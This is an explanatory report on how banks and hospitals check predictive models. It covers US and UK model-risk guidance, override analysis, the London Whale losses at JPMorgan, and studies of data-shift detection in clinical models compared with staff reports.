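The Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), was the main US standard for the next 15 years. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes.

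Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and it can fail if any of them is missing. A reviewer whose bonus rises with the volume of lending has little incentive to find fault with a model that approves many loans. A reviewer who cannot follow the mathematics may miss the fault, and one whom managers can ignore will not get it corrected. If their accounts are accurate, Zillow's former analysts lacked influence.

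The people who validated a model were generally not to be those who had developed it or used it, or anyone with a stake in whether it passed. Developers and users could do some of the testing, but an independent party had to review their work. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, and validation had three elements:

- Evaluating conceptual soundness means judging the model's design, assumptions and choice of variables.
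- *Ongoing monitoring* includes checking whether changes in products, clients or market conditions require the bank to adjust or replace the model.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's output with what happened. *Back-testing* is one form of it, which uses a period outside the data that built the model and matches the model's forecast horizon.

The Federal Reserve emphasized that validation is an important check in good economic times, when risk estimates can become too optimistic and recent data contain few signs of stress. Loan officers also have the least reason to doubt a model at those times.

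The longer document attached to the letter, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), treats an override as a sign that the model has some limitation, and tells banks to record the reasons and track how the overridden cases turned out. A model often needs revision if users override it frequently or if their overrides consistently improve its results. Loan officers could thus contribute evidence about a model through their ordinary decisions, even if they never suspected a shift.

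### A credit model with new borrowers

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a month and uses a model to predict default within 12 months. At first, 5% of the loans come through a comparison website, whose users often have irregular incomes. Of those borrowers, 8% default, compared with 4% of the others. The two groups look alike on every input the model uses, so it predicts an average risk of 4.2% for both, which is correct for the bank as a whole. The website then becomes popular and supplies 30% of the loans. The overall default rate rises to 5.2%, but the model still predicts 4.2%.

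Ongoing monitoring might start with the *population stability index*, a common way for banks to compare old and new borrowers. For each group of borrowers, the bank calculates

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

and adds up the results. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and a total above 0.25 means a large one. Here the index is close to zero for every input in the model. For the source of the application it is 0.52, but the bank will calculate that figure only if somebody thinks of tracking the source. The loan officers who handle the website's applications are well placed to suggest it. A validator who checks only the model's inputs would find nothing wrong.

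Outcomes analysis takes longer. By the formula used earlier, the bank needs about 2,700 loans to detect a rise in the default rate from 4.2% to 5.2%. That is nearly three months of lending, and the bank must then wait a year for the last of those loans to reach the model's horizon. If it tests the website's borrowers separately, it needs only about 216 loans, or three weeks of lending, but it must still wait the year. The separate test also shows that a general downturn is an unlikely explanation, because the other borrowers still default at 4%.

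If the bank skips that diagnosis, it may raise every prediction by one percentage point. Its forecast of total defaults would be right, but the predictions for ordinary borrowers would go from 0.2 to 1.2 points too high, and those for the website's borrowers would still be 2.8 points too low. The average error per borrower would grow from about 1.3 to 1.7 points. A validator who looked only at total defaults would approve this correction. An overlay for the website's borrowers would do much better until the developers could add a measure of income stability to the model.

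Someone also has to act during the year before the outcomes are known. A validator with enough standing could get the bank to limit the website's loans until then. Otherwise, the bank may make another 3,600 of them.

### What overrides would reveal about this model

Now suppose loan officers read applicants' bank statements and turn down a fifth of the website applicants the model would accept. Of those they turn down, 16% would have defaulted, compared with 6% of the rest. The officers have relevant information that the model lacks, and their overrides prevent losses.

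The same overrides make the model look better than it is. The website's loans now default at 6% instead of 8%, so the bank needs about 870 of them to detect the error in a back-test, four times as many as before. Officers who correct a model can therefore delay its repair unless the bank records their overrides.

A bank cannot prove from its records alone that the refusals were right, because it never sees whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of them and compare the results. Approvals against the model's recommendation are easier to judge because the bank can see whether those borrowers repay.

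Overrides that improve results are the stronger of the two warning signs in the 2011 guidance, because a high override rate could also mean that officers distrust a sound model or want to meet a sales target. A high rate in a hospital can similarly reflect alert fatigue.

### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis, but gives banks much more freedom in how to carry them out.

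| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and organizational standing |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither developed nor use the model | Rigor of the review matters, not the organizational structure |
| How often | Review at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| If results stay outside the bank's limits | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment is warranted | The same steps may be warranted |
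| Banks addressed | All that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Overrides | Record, track and analyze them | No mention in the parts on model use, validation and monitoring |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

The change on overrides matters most for front-line users. The Federal Reserve still values their feedback, and notes that business managers may question a model's methods when its results are unexpected. But such feedback requires someone to form an opinion and voice it, which analysis of overrides does not. A bank may continue to analyze overrides, and the general advice on monitoring would support doing so.

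The agencies now list overlays, along with adjustment and redevelopment, as possible responses to a model that no longer performs as expected. They also recommend using outcomes analysis to evaluate expert judgment when a model's design relies heavily on it. If applied to overlays, this analysis would compare each one with the losses that followed.

A change in the definition of a model could weaken this check. The 2011 definition covered methods whose inputs came entirely from expert judgment, as long as the output was a number. The 2026 definition covers only complex quantitative methods and leaves out simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation. The earlier overlay for hotel loans was a simple multiplication, so a US bank could treat a similar calculation as outside the guidance, though the guidance would still cover the model being corrected. The Federal Reserve still expects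 banks to use their general risk management to set controls on tools that the guidance leaves out.

The same expectation applies to generative and agentic AI, although the agencies exclude both from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers an ordinary machine-learning model that predicts default, but not a language model that summarizes loan applications, even if the summaries influence the same decisions.

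Smaller banks generally fall outside the guidance too, although it may be relevant to those with complex models or unusual activities. The OCC (2026) also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and its handbook booklet on model risk.

The Federal Reserve states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner would therefore need to connect a bank's lack of an independent reviewer to an unsafe or unsound practice or a violation of law before criticizing the bank for it.

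### The UK principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, gives more detailed guidance on overlays. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce model risk.

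The last of these covers overlays, which the regulator calls post-model adjustments. Banks are to document and justify them and have them reviewed, with more scrutiny for larger ones. In the hotel example, such a review could have tested how the managers chose the amount.

The regulator also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk management. Validators can then take objections to that manager if no one else acts on them. The principles do not exclude generative AI, although the regulator wrote them before banks used it widely.

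### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. The trades came from the London operation of its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. One trader's positions were so large that others in the market called him the "London Whale". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

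The case is a useful test of effective challenge because the bank had an independent Model Review Group, which approved the risk model at the center of the affair almost ten months after the 2011 guidance was issued. The model calculated *value at risk* (VaR), here the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20.

In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days. The bank's leaders temporarily raised the overall limit, and the office hurried to introduce a new VaR model it had developed itself. The new model took effect at the end of the month and cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million.

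The reviewers questioned the model's reliance on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand, but they approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it did not do. JPMorgan's task force concluded in 2013 that the reviewers had required only limited back-testing and had not analyzed the results closely enough. It also found signs that pressure from the office had sped up the review. In one spreadsheet, a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of the average the modeler had intended, which probably halved the model's measure of volatility.

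Back-testing could in principle have exposed an error of this size fairly quickly. Suppose the correct VaR was twice the reported figure, and daily results were independent and normally distributed. Losses would then exceed the reported VaR on about one day in five. The chance of four or more such losses in 27 trading days would be 83%, compared with 4% if the reported VaR were right.

But a back-test works only if outcomes are reported honestly. The Senate investigators found that the traders had begun to value their positions too favorably, and that by mid-March this concealed more than $400 million of losses. The traders whose risk the model measured also supplied the results the bank would have used to check it.

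The office had many other warnings. Its trades breached risk limits more than 330 times between January and April. The portfolio's estimated loss from a slight rise in the cost of insuring against default exceeded its limit by more than 1,000%. In February another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the estimate. It was close to the final loss partly by luck, since it described a rare worst case and was not a forecast, but it was still a reason to examine the portfolio.

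The bank's systems detected the danger, but managers misinterpreted the warnings. They had to decide whether the portfolio was breaching its limits because it was dangerous or because the measures were wrong, and they repeatedly blamed the measures. Staff in the office believed that the old VaR model overstated the risk. This was plausible, because risk models often do, but it also suited an office that would otherwise have had to cut its positions.

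When one model's estimate is twice another's, a bank can run both and keep to the stricter limit until it understands the difference. JPMorgan did not return to the old model until May, when it restated the office's average first-quarter VaR as $129 million, up from the $67 million it had reported in April.

All three conditions for effective challenge were weak. The office that needed a lower VaR had built the model and pressed for its approval, the review was not rigorous enough, and nobody enforced the requirements the reviewers had set. According to the Senate report, the OCC, the bank's supervisor, also failed to investigate the sustained breaches and did not notice when some of the office's monthly reports stopped arriving.

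The 2026 guidance would not necessarily have prevented the rush. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use. An office that is over its limits could call its need for a new model urgent. Whether the exception does harm would depend on who decides what is urgent and whether the old limit stays in force until validation is complete.

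### Whether such guidance reduces model failures

The London Whale case shows that a bank with a review group can still approve a faulty model. We cannot estimate from it how often such groups succeed, because when a reviewer stops a model before anyone uses it, there is no loss and no Senate investigation.

We also can't learn much by counting failures before and after 2011. The guidance applied to the agencies' banks at the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. New stress tests, higher capital requirements and the economic recovery from the financial crisis could each have reduced US banks' losses from models in those years. The agencies base the 2026 revision on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and the Federal Reserve offers no figures on how many model failures the earlier guidance prevented.

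The new $30 billion threshold may allow a better comparison. Researchers could follow banks just above and just below it and compare how quickly their models' predictions become less accurate. But if banks on both sides kept their old practices, as they are free to do, researchers would learn little about effective challenge from finding no difference.

Banks could produce more direct evidence. When a validator's objection leads to a change, the bank can keep running the old model in the background and compare both versions' predictions with later outcomes. It can also give validators a copy of a model with a planted fault, such as an outdated relationship between income and default, and record whether they find it and how long they take. This would repeat the design of the clinical trials with people whose job is to look for errors. The test can measure validators' competence, but not whether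 they have the influence to stop a profitable model.

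## Statistical monitoring and staff reports in hospitals

Hospitals, like banks, can use software to check a model's data and results instead of waiting for staff to complain. It is fairer to compare staff reports with the automated monitoring a hospital could run for similar effort than with no safeguard, which would make the reports look useful, or with a perfect one, which would make them look poor.

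The value of staff reports also depends on whether staff find problems that the software misses. Suppose software catches 60% of harmful shifts and staff catch 40%. If the software also catches every shift that staff catch, the hospital still catches only 60%, though staff may report some shifts sooner. If staff and software detect shifts independently, the hospital catches 76%.

### Checks on inputs and checks on outcomes

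Some automated checks compare a model's current inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period. Others compare predictions with what happened to patients, which takes longer and can mislead when treatment changes the outcome. On the hypothetical ward, each kind would miss something:

| Shift on the ward | Share of patients with a high reading (32% before) | Comparison of predictions with outcomes |
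|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 64%, though every predicted risk is correct | Calibration holds, AUC falls |
| Prevalence | 26% | Calibration worsens, AUC holds |
| Concept | 32%, so an input check finds nothing | Calibration worsens, AUC falls |

An input check can also miss a change in something nobody records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of software that screens for diabetic eye disease. Developers may test it on images from many kinds of clinic, but hospitals may then use it mostly where image quality is poor. The original accuracy figures would no longer apply, and the records may not include the feature that explains the change.

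Whether a check on outcomes detects a failing model depends on the measure it uses. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 studies of clinical models under shifts over time. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that measured it, but discrimination got worse in only three of 12. All 15 studies had tried to repair a model, so they probably overrepresent models that deteriorated. Even so, a hospital that tracked only the AUC, a measure of discrimination, would have missed most of these problems.

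### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared both kinds of check on 239,235 chest X-rays. The images were from 2016 to 2020 and came from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They used a model to identify 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

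The researchers tested three detectors that don't need correct diagnoses. One used the images, which a neural network had reduced to 512 numbers each. Another used the model's 14 outputs for each image, and the third used both. Each detector measured how much a new group of X-rays differed from an older group, then shuffled the X-rays between the groups many times to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large. If that happened less than 5% of the time, the detector gave an alarm.

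In the main COVID-19 test, the combined detector compared earlier and later samples of 500 images. It detected the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, with a delay. The model's average AUC barely changed, so tracking performance alone would not have revealed the shift.

That does not prove that the model needed correcting. It may have detected the 14 findings as well as before, although COVID-19 was not one of them. The average could also have hidden a decline in performance on one finding, since scores for single findings were more sensitive to other shifts, but noisier. And the reference answers were extracted by software from radiologists' reports, so a new disease could have made those answers less reliable.

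Kore and colleagues write that the changes were "obvious to human radiologists", who saw an unusual lung pattern become common while other patients stayed away. The study did not record when radiologists noticed, but the hospital hardly needed a detector for this shift.

Less dramatic changes took far more images to detect. The researchers simulated an influx of men by replacing part of the new sample with X-rays of men only, leaving the usual share of men in the rest. The combined detector never gave an alarm with 500 images, but with 4,000 it did when the men-only part reached 40% of the sample. Trillium collects 4,000 images in about a month on average.

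Counting patients by sex would have detected the change much sooner. If half the patients were men before this influx, it would raise their share to 70%. By the formula used earlier, a clerk would need to count only 37 patients to detect that increase. Image detectors are therefore most useful for changes that the hospital does not record or does not think to count.

The detectors were also more sensitive to changes in some age groups than in others. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% more patients aged 65 or over to trigger one. This may be partly because young patients were rare. The smaller addition raised their share from 6% to about 11%, while the larger one raised the share of older patients from 62% to about 73%. But Kore and colleagues did not find the same pattern for inpatients and outpatients. They warn that a detector could miss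 shifts that affect particular groups.

### Detecting and repairing shifts in Toronto

Finding a shift helps patients only if the hospital can repair the model. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated detection and repair with records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data up to August 2020. Their method for detecting shifts used only the model's outputs.

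The detector raised alarms for younger patients and for patients from nursing homes. It also raised an alarm when the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not when they moved one from academic hospitals to community ones. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). With these changes, the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by about 0.12.

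Two of the hospitals had switched to the more sensitive troponin test, the change cardiologists could hardly miss, but the detector found no shift. Staff could therefore have correctly reported a change that made no detectable difference to this model's outputs. However, the detector could not measure whether those outputs were still accurate.

The researchers found no overall shift when they compared all pandemic patients with earlier ones, but they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used 14-day windows.

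Subasri and colleagues then retrained the model whenever the detector gave an alarm. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. But they report an AUC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. Yet its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main disease groups they report. They also chose the retraining settings by comparing results within the simulation, so a hospital that had to choose them in advance might gain less.

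A model trained on all seven hospitals had an AUC 0.04 higher at both academic and community hospitals. But community hospitals gained slightly more from a model first trained on community hospitals, and adding more community data made the model worse at academic ones.

Human expertise can also help repair models. Guo and colleagues describe models that ranked patients less well after a hospital changed its record system. Automatically matching the old codes to the new ones did not help, but the decline was smaller when clinical experts grouped the inputs by what each one measured.

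### Alarms about harmless changes

A statistical test can show that two sets of patients differ, but not whether the difference matters. Suppose the share of men rises from 50% to 52%. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month would detect this in about four months by the earlier formula, even if sex had no effect on the model's accuracy. Hospitals with more data will detect even smaller differences.

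Testing more inputs separately produces more false alarms. The Toronto model had 91 inputs. If a hospital tested each one every month at the 5% level, it would expect four or five false alarms a month even if nothing had changed. A single test of all the inputs together avoids this, but its alarm does not identify which input changed. Kore and colleagues think there is still no trustworthy automated way to find the cause.

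*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. The group points out that the size of a change in performance may not reflect its clinical consequences, and recommends setting thresholds in advance according to the possible harm. Extra false positives might be acceptable in a screening program, but a model that decides who needs urgent care should have a strict limit on missed cases.

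Even a minor technical change can have a large effect. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a test of breast-screening software in which an update to the mammography equipment tripled the share of women the unchanged model would have recalled. An alarm on the model's inputs would give staff a reason to investigate, but someone who knew about the update would find the cause much faster.

Ignoring input alarms because accuracy looks steady is also risky. In a simplified version of an example from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks the model each month on 90 men and 10 women, because nine in ten patients are men. The model is wrong for 10% of men and 30% of women, so the sample shows an error rate of 12%. If the patient mix reverses, the true rate becomes 28%, but the same sample still shows 12%, so somebody has to realize that the sample is out of date.

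### What hospitals do

US hospitals increasingly report checking their models. The University of Minnesota summarizes a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues, who analyzed a survey of 2,425 hospitals from 2023. About 65% used predictive models, and 61% of those checked them for accuracy. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief, give newer figures from the same annual survey:

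| Hospitals that use predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy of all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Checked accuracy of some or a few | 17% | 11% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitored some or a few after launch | Not asked | 20% |
| Did not know whether they monitored models | Not asked | 18% |

The brief's total for 2023 is 80%, well above 61%. Nong and colleagues report figures for accuracy and bias that are both close to the brief's figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models, so they probably counted only those hospitals.

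The "did not know" answers matter because the survey usually went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person does not know whether anyone monitors the models, a nurse with a concern may have trouble finding out whom to tell. The other answers may be too favorable, since hospitals reported on themselves and only 51% responded. A hospital could also count a single quick test as a check. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept questions on AI in its 2026 survey, so newer figures should follow.

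Two-thirds of the hospitals in the 2024 survey had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating predictive AI. Three-quarters made more than one group responsible, which can bring in more expertise but can also leave each group assuming that another will act.

Before launch, some hospitals run a model silently, as Dutta's and Tuttle's teams did. Staff do not see the scores, so the hospital can compare the predictions with outcomes that the model has not influenced. A silent run can also expose problems with live data. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) describes one model for which the hospital's systems held about ten different blood pressure variables. Another needed current prescriptions, which were not available in time, so doctors had to enter them by hand.

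A silent run cannot detect shifts that happen after it ends. Poddar and colleagues recommend having a team keep the model working at least through the initial pilot, but that may be too short because a shift can occur years later.

Davis and colleagues write that hospitals have long relied by default on user complaints to find problems with models after launch. They want user reports to be the last resort, because patients may already have been at risk by the time users notice errors, and lost trust is hard to regain. They recommend that a team also track planned changes, such as software upgrades and new clinical guidelines, and adjust the affected models beforehand. Tracking these changes uses what staff know about their workplace without requiring them to notice that a model is failing.

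Those who maintain a model need to tell staff about updates as well as collect their reports. Davis and colleagues (2022) describe a surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent updates, with a summary of how predictions are expected to change and a request for surgeons to report concerns. Without such a message, users could think a change made to fix the model was a new error.

Someone also needs the power to switch a model off, as Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis alerts. Davis and colleagues note that hospitals lack guidance on when to pause a model and how to support its users during the pause. If nobody tells staff about a pause, they may assume that no alerts means their patients are safe.

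### What regulators and accreditors expect

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, mainly sets expectations for manufacturers. In 2021, it and its British and Canadian counterparts published ten advisory principles for machine learning in medical devices, which include monitoring models in use. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, the FDA also emphasizes *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer sets out how it will modify a model, test the changes and reverse updates that worsen performance. Once the FDA authorizes a plan, the manufacturer is legally required to follow it when making those changes.

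Regulators usually rely on audits and on manufacturers' duty to monitor their products after sale, rather than monitoring models directly. This leaves gaps for hospitals, because half of those that use predictive AI have models they developed themselves, and models for tasks such as billing are not medical devices.

HIT Consultant reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification in June 2026 for hospitals' responsible use of AI, after issuing guidance in 2025. The standards include governance, staff training, and monitoring and validation of safety performance. Hospitals can choose not to seek certification, much as US banks can now depart from their regulators' guidance on models.

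### A direct comparison of staff and software

None of the studies described so far measured staff reports and automated monitoring on the same models over the same period. Davis and colleagues described the strengths of each but did not test them. In Wright and colleagues' collection of alert malfunctions, users found more of the malfunctions than reviews of alert counts did, but it is unclear how many of the hospitals were reviewing alert counts when the malfunctions occurred.

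A direct comparison could follow ten models at each of 20 hospitals for two years:

1. Staff get a quick way to report doubts about any of the models.
2. Software monitors each model's inputs, number of alerts and outcomes.
3. A separate team records the time of every report and alarm, and investigates them all.
4. Afterwards, a panel reviews the full data without knowing who raised which concern. It dates each shift and judges whether the shift did harm.

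The researchers could then compare how long staff and software took to find harmful shifts, how many each found, how many of their warnings were false, and how much work each required. If each model had a harmful shift every four years on average, the study would include about 100 shifts. If staff found 40 of them, the margin of error for their detection rate would be about ten percentage points, or more if several models at one hospital failed together.

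The study could also estimate how many shifts nobody found. Suppose staff find 30 shifts and software finds 40, including 20 that staff also find. Staff have found half of the software's 40. If they also found half of the shifts the software missed, there were 60 shifts in total. Staff and software together found 50, so neither found the other ten. The true number missed is probably higher, because obvious shifts are easy for both to find.

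This estimate requires the team to leave a fault in place long enough for both staff and software to find it. That would be unacceptable for a sepsis model but might be acceptable for one that predicts missed appointments. For riskier models, the team should repair the fault at once, even though it will then learn only which warning came first.

### Who should do what, and the problem of cost

The evidence so far favors using software for statistical monitoring, since it can detect missing alerts, fewer blood tests or a slow loss of calibration across thousands of patients. Staff are better placed to report a new scanner, a new treatment or an absurd prediction, and to explain why an alarm occurred. Clinicians and analysts then need to decide together whether the change matters, and a named person or committee needs the authority to pause or repair the model.

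Guo and colleagues cite an estimate of $200,000 to integrate a single model into clinical work, and monitoring adds to that cost. Relying on people is also expensive, and Davis and colleagues consider automated monitoring less demanding than having experts watch for upcoming changes and investigate users' complaints. A hospital can start inexpensively with daily counts of alerts and missing inputs.

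Statistical monitoring is harder for small hospitals because they see fewer cases. A hospital with a tenth of Trillium's volume would need about ten months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays. Relying on staff does not solve this problem, because they also see fewer cases. In 2024, 59% of US hospitals with fewer than 100 beds used predictive AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local checks were more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger health systems.

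Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could pool their data through the networks they already use to exchange records. Vendors could do the same for their customers, since 80% of hospitals with predictive AI use models from the company that supplies their record system. Pooling would help detect a gradual change that affects all the hospitals, but it could hide a fault at one site. If one of 20 hospitals of equal size began sending weights in the wrong units, 95% of the pooled records would still be correct. Each hospital would still need its own daily checks for missing or impossible values, and its staff would need someone to call when a prediction makes no sense.
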